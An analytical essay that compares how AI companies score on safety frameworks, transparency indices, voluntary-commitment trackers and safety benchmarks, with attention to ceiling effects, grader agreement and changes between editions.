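| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
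| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median is 18%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or below, and none exceeded 50% in any dimension.

The six companies from Meta to NVIDIA are within five points of each other overall, largely because the overall score averages categories in which they differ more. Their scores range from 5% to 28% in risk treatment and from 7% to 23% in risk identification. Microsoft scored 23 points higher than xAI in treatment and 15 points lower in identification, and finished two points ahead overall. In its framework, xAI describes five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the best risk model in the industry. On security, xAI states only that it has appropriate standards. Microsoft ties specific security measures to its models' capabilities but publishes no risk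 models.

SaferAI helped write the framework that earned G42 third place, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose. Even if the graders were fair, a company advised by the people who designed the rubric would tend to write what scores well on it. G42 got 90% each for its management risk committee and annual external audits. Readers can use the published quotes to check whether those scores are deserved, but not to tell how G42 would have scored without SaferAI's help.

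### Criteria that separate almost nobody

On nine of the 65 criteria, no company scored above 10%, and on three of those nine, all twelve companies scored zero. Two of the nine cover searches for unknown risks, one by the company and one by outsiders, and a third covers using the results to update risk models. Four concern risk tolerance: two require numbers, one requires consultation with the public or regulators, and one requires a justification for accepting more risk than other industries do. The remaining two are a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, and a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators.

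The near-impossible criteria make up about 13% of the total weight. If SaferAI dropped them, Anthropic would rise from 34% to about 39% and Cohere from 8% to about 9%, so the range would grow from 26 points to 30. These criteria therefore explain only a small part of why the scores are low and close together.

On at least a dozen more criteria, ten or eleven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. These scores distinguish one or two leaders but show almost no difference among the rest. For example, only Anthropic scored above 10% for having an oversight body outside its board of directors. Six companies got 75% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, and only xAI and Cohere got 10%. That criterion separates the companies at the bottom of the table better than most of the demanding criteria do.

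Criteria that everyone fails can still be worth keeping. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a workstream for identifying new categories of risk, but the current version has nothing equivalent, so OpenAI scores zero for unknown risks. Without that criterion, the ratings couldn't reflect the dropped commitment or credit a company that made it again.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI's peer ceiling is the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best-scoring practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. It helps distinguish a standard that no company has reached from a practice that most companies haven't adopted.

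| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | 17% | 28% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

A high ceiling with a low median, as in governance, suggests that good practices exist but most companies don't use them. The median score for a management risk committee is zero, although G42 has one. Banks and nuclear operators have had such committees for decades, so AI companies have little excuse for not knowing about them. A low ceiling suggests that nobody has worked out how to meet the criteria well. Stelling and colleagues think this may be true of risk analysis, where companies would have to measure dangers that have not yet occurred.

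The 28% ceiling for risk analysis appears to be a mistake, however. The detailed table gives ceilings of 23% for setting a risk tolerance (35% of the dimension) and 48% for turning that tolerance into measurable thresholds (the other 65%). Their weighted average is 39%, and the same calculation reproduces the published ceilings for identification and treatment. The published 28% is OpenAI's score, the highest of any single company. With a 39% ceiling for risk analysis, the overall ceiling would be about 54%. Risk analysis would still have the lowest ceiling and the smallest gap between median and ceiling, but the gap would be 22 points instead of 11. This larger gap weakens the argument that companies lack methods rather than the will to use them.

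A low ceiling doesn't prove that a practice is out of reach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's mid-2025 scores for five companies. xAI then had 50% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, as a severity multiplied by a probability. By March 2026, xAI and every other rated company had zero. Either xAI had removed something it had shown to be possible, or the graders had become stricter about the same kind of statement. The new ceiling of zero doesn't show what companies are able to do in either case.

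High ceilings also warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues regard five of the companies as leading in capabilities, but other companies hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. The researchers acknowledge that these other companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Taking the highest of twelve scores also picks up any score that the graders set too high by mistake. G42's conflict of interest matters little here, since leaving the company out would lower the overall ceiling by only about 1.5 points.

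A rater could rescale the results by dividing each score by the 51% ceiling. This turns Anthropic's 34% into 67%, the median of 18% into 35%, and Cohere's 8% into 16%. The new figures measure how much of the industry's best current practice a company has adopted, and they make Anthropic's mark look respectable. They don't separate the companies any better, because every difference grows by the same factor. Anthropic's score is still 4.25 times Cohere's, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI grows from one point to two, and the effect of a single disputed level on the halting criterion grows from 0.8 points to 1.6.

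Dividing each score by the highest score any company received on that criterion would distort the ratios. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA would get full marks on the criterion for a company's own search for unknown risks, even though they barely acknowledge such a search.

### Whether the benchmark is too demanding

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard. They argue that regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to offer as much assurance as other dangerous industries do, and that the assessment is meant to measure how far companies are from that standard. Waiting for safety practices to mature through accidents, as aviation did, is a poor option if some accidents could be irreversible.

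One objection is that part of the standard requires methods that don't exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out open questions about quantitative risk models for advanced AI, based on a review of research and a workshop with 22 experts. Several SaferAI staff co-wrote it, including two who also designed these ratings. It seems harsh to mark a company down for not stating the probability of a catastrophe when specialists are still debating how to estimate one. But the two criteria that require numerical risk tolerances make up only 4.7% of the total, so this objection can't explain the median score of 18%.

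Another objection is that firm, detailed promises may be unwise in a young field. SaferAI scores "we may" below "we will", but some people in the industry argue that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility is useful if a framework is mainly a tool for internal learning. If outsiders are supposed to hold a company to its framework, as California's law assumes, vague wording is a defect and deserves the low score.

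Companies also get credit for having a process, whatever its quality. A company can get a good score for capability thresholds that are too high to detect any risks, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise. So even with a demanding rubric, the highest-scoring companies aren't necessarily the safest.

The public mostly sees the low numbers without the reasoning. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even Anthropic was nowhere near strong risk management. This fairly describes the gap between the frameworks and the benchmark. But a reader used to school marks may take 18% to mean that a company has done almost nothing, when part of the shortfall comes from standards that no AI company has ever met.

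### From the 2024 edition to 2026

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. xAI did worst, according to Chow in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The maximum grade was 5. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes only grades above 4 as "strong", and no company was near that level.

The July 2025 edition replaced that scale with percentages and considered only frameworks, whereas the first edition had counted all public documents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than before, but this doesn't show that either had become less careful. For example, Anthropic had published research in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, but it gets no credit for this because its framework doesn't mention the practice. The graders had a sensible reason for the narrower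 scope, since an old paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. But the changes mean that readers can't convert a 2024 grade into a percentage to measure a company's progress or decline.

The mid-2025 and March 2026 scores are easier to compare because the scope and scale stayed the same. The mid-2025 scores for three dimensions are in the sheet on risk analysis, as well as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

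| Company | Identification | Analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% → 26% | 26% → 21% | 48% → 49% |
| OpenAI | 27% → 32% | 34% → 28% | 38% → 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% → 22% | 31% → 21% | 16% → 11% |
| Meta | 33% → 23% | 36% → 27% | 15% → 15% |
| xAI | 5% → 22% | 31% → 21% | 23% → 16% |

All five companies' scores for risk analysis fell, by between 5 and 10 percentage points. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the project, so the graders or the rubric must also have changed. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed, but at least one criterion became stricter. In mid-2025 it required a company to define its risk tolerance for "most" risks, and by March 2026 it required this for "all" risks. On that criterion, Meta fell from 90% to 75% and xAI fell from 90% to 50%. The stated reason for xAI's lower score is that it has defined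 no tolerance for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

Some of the decline reflects weaker promises. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils responsible for safety decisions, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". The new framework also describes one danger point as a "substantial" acceleration of AI research, dropping the earlier example of a doubling in pace. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but its August 2025 framework says only that it may share unredacted documents with them. Neither company explained these changes.

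xAI's behaviour was worse than its change in score suggests. An earlier draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final version a month later contained no such thresholds. A rating of frameworks can lower a company's score for deleting a threshold, but it has no way to mark the company down for having crossed it.

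The newest score for Anthropic is already out of date because it covers the May 2025 version of the company's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that it released a substantially different policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, although Anthropic published its reasons at length. This was probably the most widely discussed change to any safety framework, but if Anthropic lost its entire 50% on the halting criterion and nothing else in its score changed, its total would fall by only 1.6 points, to just behind OpenAI's.

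### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is as strict as SaferAI but covers much more than written frameworks. Stein-Perlman (2025) lists actions that companies could take, gathers public information on what seven of them are doing, and combines weighted criteria into category scores and an overall score. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the scores are more than a year old.

Many of them are zero:

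| Category | Highest score | Companies at 0%, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about risks | 35% | 3 |
| Planning for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon | 26% | 4 |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse through APIs | 14% | 3 |
| Protecting model weights and code | 5% | 5 |

The last category's standard almost guarantees a floor effect. To meet it, a company must be ready to withstand top-priority attacks by the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. A company with ordinary corporate security and one with none would both score close to zero. Those scores may accurately reflect their ability to stop such an attack, but they don't help someone choose between the two. In a category with a more attainable standard, Stein-Perlman gave scores from 0% to 70%, so the percentage scale itself isn't what compresses the scores.

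His site and SaferAI rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders, largely because he counts research and other conduct that SaferAI leaves out.

A commenter on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman defended his numbers only as much better than nothing and better than any available substitute. SaferAI can explain a score on a single criterion because it describes each of the seven levels, but it has no description of a framework that scores 34% overall. Two companies could reach that total by making almost entirely different promises.

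## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and its yes-or-no items

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each scored as either one point or zero. In December 2025 the total scores ranged from 14 to 95, a much wider spread than SaferAI's 8% to 34%. Seven companies, including most of the largest, clustered in the middle, between 26 and 46.

The score measures disclosure, and safety is only one of the subjects covered. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company oversees that use. By a rough count, 22 of the 100 indicators concern safety. These cover risks, safeguards in the model and in products built on it, and monitoring after release. Other indicators cover water use, the organisation chart and payments for licensed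 data.

### Earning and contesting a point

In 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, for a total of 1,300 decisions. Two team members scored every case separately and agreed on 89.4% of them, compared with about 85% in both earlier editions. They would have agreed on roughly 57% by chance, since most of the initial scores were zeros. The team settled the other 138 cases, about eleven per company, by discussion. If those discussions were no better than coin tosses, two companies' totals would have to differ by about 4.5 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, and Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 would be too close.

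The team then sent every company its provisional scores, with reasons, and gave it a week to respond. Many responded through long email exchanges or meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, which is more than the gap between any two adjacent companies in the middle group. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. This stage corrects mistakes and brings out new information, but it also rewards companies that put staff time into arguing their case.

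### What a yes or no leaves out

Each indicator has a threshold, and the score doesn't reflect differences between disclosures that fall on the same side of it. One indicator requires developers to disclose the type and amount of hardware used to train the model. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 processors. In 2025 it disclosed the type of processor and the total hours of use but not the number of processors, and it received the same score on this indicator as if it had disclosed nothing.

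Scores also don't reflect differences between answers that meet the threshold. AI21 Labs told the researchers in 2024 that it had trained its model on 768 processors of one type and 2,048 of another. A year later it gave "about 1,500 processors" and a rough split between makers, and Wan and colleagues note that the vaguer answer did not change its score. Another indicator covers the standards a model supports for working with other software. Alibaba publishes worked examples and some companies only name the standards, but they all get the point.

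A company can also earn points by saying that an indicator doesn't apply. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM stated that it does not train its models on customers' usage data and had not acquired any new human-made data. The first statement earned two points and the second earned three, one for each indicator on the subject. To earn the same three points, a company that does pay people to produce data must disclose its main sources, the instructions it gives the workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. It can still earn the third point if it admits that it doesn't know the working conditions. Giving credit for a clear "no" makes sense in a disclosure index because it tells readers something, but this scoring can count a single fact three times.

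### The 17-point fall in 2025

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies that wrote their own reports | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators that no company met | 18 | 4 | 2 or 3 |

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but in 2023 the researchers relied only on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from new disclosure that the index had prompted.

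The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators, the companies and the reporting all changed at once. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the research team, gives the drop from 58 to 40 with a caution that the criteria had changed. The published totals show that the change of companies mattered a great deal as well:

| Companies included | Average score | Change |
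|---|---|---|
| All 14 in 2024 | 58.0 | – |
| The nine that returned in 2025, with their 2024 scores | 55.3 | −2.7 |
| The same nine, with their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points come from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

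Mistral accounts for two thirds of the fall among the nine returning companies. Its score dropped from 55 to 18 after it stopped writing its own report and its flagship changed from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to a closed one. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only 1.9 points on average, from 56.0 to 54.1. Some of their individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

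The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. One company said its team was too busy.

The new indicators make it harder to compare even the same seven companies over time, because only nine of the 100 are unchanged. The researchers adapted 36 from older indicators and wrote 55 new ones, on subjects such as synthetic training data and government contracts. They deliberately made several harder to satisfy. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for clearly describing several of its model's abilities, even in terms as generic as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have, and seven of the 13 companies did so. A company that says outsiders can reproduce its tests must now publish the code and prompts.

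But the revision made some points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. A company that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, can get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it. The totals don't show whether the new indicators are harder overall, or by how much.

### Linking editions through unchanged indicators

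Exam boards have the same problem when they write a new exam. One solution is to repeat some old questions, so that any change in the results on those questions reflects the students and not the exam. Suppose the nine returning companies had met 55% of the index's unchanged indicators in both 2024 and 2025. Their disclosure on those subjects would have held steady, and the new indicators would be the likely cause of the 6-point fall in their total scores. If they had met 55% in 2024 but only 49% in 2025, reduced disclosure could explain the whole fall.

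Wan and colleagues compared companies' answers on the nine unchanged indicators, but they report examples rather than a linked score. They give several examples of lost information from these and other indicators. AI21 Labs disclosed a training set of 1.2 trillion words or word fragments in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplies its computing power, though nine of the 13 companies name theirs. These losses are real under any rubric, but the researchers chose them to illustrate decline, so they don't show how common it was.

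The official Foundation Model Transparency Index repository includes scores for individual indicators, so an outsider could calculate the average change on the nine unchanged indicators, but the result would probably be inconclusive. Nine companies and nine indicators give only 81 answers to compare. If a fifth of them changed between editions, the margin of error on the average change would be about ten percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a 6-point fall from no change. With 45 unchanged indicators, the margin would be about four points.

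Adapted indicators could help link the editions if the changes are trivial. For example, the indicator on the size of the training data has nearly the same wording in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) as in the 2025 edition, and IBM got the point both times. The linking indicators would also need to cover a fair sample of subjects. Copyright lawsuits have made companies more reluctant to discuss training data, so a link that relied heavily on data indicators would exaggerate the general decline.

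### The companies in the middle

Wan and colleagues divide the 2025 scores into three groups, with averages of 78, 36 and 15. The table also shows how many of the 22 safety indicators each company met, calculated from its published percentages in the four relevant categories.

| Company | Total | Safety indicators met, of 22 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 21 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 15 | Company |
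| AI21 Labs | 66 | 16 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 16 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 11 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 14 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 17 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 8 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 2 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 2 | Researchers |

Scores vary widely within the groups. IBM is 23 points ahead of Writer, which is in the same group. Alibaba, at the bottom of the middle group, is 20 points behind Anthropic in that group but only 8 ahead of Mistral in the group below.

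The middle group includes five Frontier Model Forum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues attribute these companies' similar scores to incentives. They also considered whether the forum might coordinate its members' disclosures, but they know of no evidence that it does.

Some evidence supports the incentive explanation. Amazon came last in 2023 with 12 points and scored 41 the next year, as might be expected if the low rank had embarrassed it. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The three leaders all sell mainly to businesses, which have more use for details about training data and risks than ordinary consumers do. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises IBM's score of 95 and its 23-point lead. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, according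 to the researchers' classification, and it scored 39.

DeepSeek, which isn't a member, scored between OpenAI and Meta, so the pattern is also less neat than Wan and colleagues suggest when they place the five in the exact middle of the ranking. If the 13 companies were ranked at random, any five chosen in advance would fall within six neighbouring places about 3% of the time. Wan and colleagues also sorted companies by business model, home country and several other characteristics, and with that many groupings, one could easily look striking by chance.

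The indicators separate the five companies well enough, but most of the differences cancel out in the total. This mostly rules out another possibility, that the companies differ in ways the indicators can't detect. Wan and colleagues published the share of indicators on which each pair of companies got the same result. Across the ten pairs of forum members, the average pair differed on 26 indicators but by only 7 points in total. OpenAI and Meta differed on 34 indicators, but their totals were only 4 points apart because OpenAI alone earned 19 of those points and Meta alone earned 15.

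Anthropic and OpenAI are an exception. They differed on only 15 indicators, and Anthropic earned the point on 13 of them, so the two companies disclose much the same things, with Anthropic disclosing somewhat more.

Differences on individual indicators cancel out most between OpenAI and DeepSeek, which finished 3 points apart but got different results on 47 of the 100 indicators. That is about as many as if each had chosen at random which ones to meet. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built its model but met 17 of the 22 safety indicators, more than any company except IBM. DeepSeek was fairly open about its model and its computing power but met only two of the 22. A reader who judged safety disclosure by the total would think the two companies were nearly equal.

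The incentive explanation could still be right about how much these companies disclose, since they could reach similar totals with different disclosures. But concern about competitors would produce the same result even if the companies had no interest in rankings. Anthropic declined to provide information on 27 indicators, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose what 30 indicators require, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33. These indicators account for about half of the points each company missed. Google explained that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could show rivals how it builds its models. Smaller companies have such secrets too, though they may have more to gain from being open.

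### Who writes the report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25. A company can report things that no outsider could look up, such as how it organises its staff. But companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive, in which case they would have scored poorly anyway.

To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that anyone can check from public materials, such as whether a company releases its model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap of 18 percentage points would leave 11 of the 29 percentage points for the effect of writing the report.

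This check also has a ceiling effect. All 13 companies earned the points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes to their models, so two of the six indicators could not show any difference. On the other four, the gap is about 28 percentage points, almost as large as the gap in the totals, which would mean that the report itself had almost no effect. But four indicators are too few to rely on, and the new disclosures in 2024 suggest that writing a report can matter a lot. The true effect could be anywhere from negligible to more than 15 points.

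Only companies that had written their own reports earned points on 33 of the indicators. The six companies that had not (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) all scored zero on those, so a third of the index did not affect how they ranked against each other. Twenty of the 33 indicators are in the domain that covers data and computing power.

Outsiders also miss public information. The researchers had an AI agent search for the same evidence on these six companies. On average, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. They combined the two sets of findings, but each search missed so much that both probably missed some of the same evidence. Anthropic and DeepSeek could correct such gaps because they responded to their provisional scores. Anthropic finished at the top of the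 middle group without writing a report, and might have scored higher with one.

### How much room IBM has left

In 2025, there were two or three indicators that no company met. Any such indicator must be among the five that IBM missed. Wan and colleagues confirm that no company disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, and that none published what outsiders would need to reproduce tests of its safeguards. Two more of IBM's misses are in categories where at least one other company has full marks, so another company met those indicators. The fifth concerns the model's impact on society, a category where no company has full marks, so it is unclear whether any company met it.

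All 13 companies met four indicators: the two on terms of use and change logs, and two on who may use the model and for what. That brings the total number of indicators that don't separate any of the companies to six or seven. Only IBM met another six, which include naming its suppliers of licensed data and releasing the code to train and run its model. Those six separate IBM from the other twelve companies but don't help to rank the twelve. The remaining 87 or 88 indicators do help to rank them, a much larger share than in SaferAI's rubric.

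A company that matched the best disclosure on every indicator would score 97 or 98 on the transparency index, so almost every indicator is achievable for at least one company. The equivalent figure for SaferAI's ratings, the peer ceiling, is about half of the available marks. Every company except IBM still has plenty of room to improve on the transparency index, and Writer, in second place, could gain 28 points.

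Other companies might find IBM's score hard to match. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million in total, and it has less to lose by explaining how it built a small model than Google or OpenAI would with their flagship models. IBM's report also closely follows the format of the sample answers that the researchers gave to companies. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores. Readers can partly check this because the researchers publish IBM's answers and the reason for each point.

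A company can earn some of those points and still have room to improve. IBM was the only company to earn the point for describing its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. But some of the datasets on its list are not public, and the rule requires nothing for data that a company developed itself. IBM already has the point, so publishing those datasets would not change its score on that indicator.

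## Pledge trackers, policy scorecards and safety benchmarks

Once a company has published a safety policy, a rater who gives credit simply for having one can't register any further improvement. Scorecards, pledge trackers and benchmarks that give credit for a promise, a document or a passed test should therefore be the ratings most prone to ceiling effects. Many of their individual items do have a ceiling, although their total scores are often more spread out than SaferAI's.

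### The 2023 policy scorecard

In October 2023 the UK government published 42 recommended practices, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, published an assessment of these policies by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, titled *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Each practice was worth up to 2 points, for a maximum total of 84, and a policy earned 1 point for "maybe" meeting a practice. The researchers gave an A for 90% or more, a B for 80%, and so on down to an F for less than 50%.

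The table compares the results with the same companies' scores on two stricter rubrics, SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's.

| Company | 2023 scorecard | SaferAI, 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% (B) | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 75% (C) | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 75% (C) | 18% | – |
| OpenAI | 74% (C) | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Amazon | 58% (E) | 18% | – |
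| Meta | 48% (F) | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |

In 2023, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were ahead of OpenAI by one point out of 84, the difference between "maybe" and "meets" on a single practice. The half credit for "maybe" also helped companies with vague policies. A company rated "maybe" on all 42 practices would have scored 50%, ahead of Meta.

All six companies received credit for conducting safety research, but none did for inviting outsiders to examine its training data or for preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic lost points on data partly because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data, so a scorecard based on written replies partly measures how well each company understood the question.

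The six companies averaged 69% in 2023 and 24% on SaferAI's rubric, but the lower average doesn't mean their policies got worse. Google DeepMind scored 75% while it was still preparing its first safety framework, and SaferAI gave it 20% after it had published one.

The easier 2023 rubric also separated these companies more, with 34 percentage points between first and last, compared with 16 on SaferAI's rubric. Some of the difference is due to Meta, which lost most of its points in 2023 on protecting its models' weights and monitoring misuse. Both are difficult for a company that lets anyone download its models. SaferAI rates only the written framework, on which Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

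### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

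| Indicators met, of 30 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 25 (83%) | OpenAI |
| 24 (80%) | Anthropic |
| 23 (77%) | Google |
| 22 (73%) | Microsoft |
| 20 (67%) | Amazon, Meta |
| 16 (53%) | IBM |
| 15 (50%) | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 13 (43%) | Cohere |
| 11 (37%) | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 4 (13%) | Apple |

The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages add up only if Adobe met 15 indicators, so the table uses that figure.

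The scores range over 70 percentage points, with no bunching at the top. On average, 8.5 of the 16 companies met each indicator, close to the half at which an indicator separates the most pairs of companies. The sample also helped spread the scores because it included companies in very different businesses. Apple had signed at least ten months after the others.

The leading companies are harder to separate. Two researchers independently scored all 480 cases and disagreed on 117, or about seven per company. The whole team then settled these disagreements by discussion. If discussion settled them no better than coin tosses would have, two companies' totals would have to differ by about four indicators to be distinguishable from chance. OpenAI, in first place, is only three indicators ahead of Microsoft, in fourth.

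All sixteen companies met two indicators, one for reporting what their models can do and one for joining a forum for sharing information. They have commercial reasons to report capabilities anyway, and every company got the forum point by belonging to the same government-run consortium. Only seven got the point for a forum that shares information about risks. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, and only Anthropic met the one on detecting insider threats.

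Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks on all four indicators, but eight of the sixteen don't make models that produce audio or images. Wang and colleagues gave those eight all four points, the same number that Apple, which does make such models, earned on the entire rubric.

Companies that largely don't develop models got no such allowance on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. The average was 17%, which matches the individual scores, although the paper also gives 22.9%. A company could therefore get either full marks or zero on a commitment that didn't apply to it. The researchers recommend that governments write separate commitments for different kinds of company, which would remove both problems.

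The commitments were so vague that the researchers set what they considered a minimum standard and ignored contradictory behaviour, so some points required very little. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company with a much stronger programme would have got the same point.

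### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project checked the sixteen original signatories after the deadline and found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

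The Midas Project also gave letter grades. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The six companies that had kept their promise were tied at the top of the pledge tracker, but none was graded above a B-. The watchdog found that companies' risk thresholds were vague across the board, including at OpenAI and Microsoft. That lowered their grades but could not affect their results on a tracker that records only whether a company kept its promise.

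The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names the same twelve that SaferAI rated and counts twenty companies that have signed, including four that signed later. Checking whether a signatory has published a framework therefore distinguishes the companies in 96 of the 190 possible pairs. That number will fall to 36 if six more companies publish one, and to zero if all twenty do.

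A tracker can delay this ceiling by also checking whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute does this for one of the ten indicators in its information-sharing domain, but it relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated xAI at the top level, "substantially implemented", based on xAI's own survey answers. The institute couldn't tell how far Meta had got. By July 2026, Meta had answered the survey and xAI had not, and Meta was at the top level while xAI's implementation was "in progress".

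OpenAI was also rated "in progress", one level below Meta, although SaferAI scored OpenAI's framework 12 percentage points higher than Meta's. When the evidence is mostly self-reported, a company that admits its work is unfinished can be rated lower than one that is more confident.

Pledge trackers also can't assess companies that made no pledges. As of July 2026, Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had done neither. Of these four, only Mistral and Z.ai would appear on a list of broken promises. Signing is also a poor guide to overall performance. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for AI and Meta declined to, yet Meta came fourth in the July index and Mistral came last.

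### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks measure how models behave, so a company can't do well on them just by publishing a document. Four of the nine indicators in the AI Safety Index's current harms domain are benchmarks. HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of harmful or biased output. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM, from a group of 45 research institutions, covers six qualities, including truthfulness and privacy. The fourth, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), combines six tests of traits such as honesty and resistance to misuse.

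The Future of Life Institute collected these scores in May 2026. It had no scores for Meta's latest model, so its reviewers graded Meta only on the other five indicators.

| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
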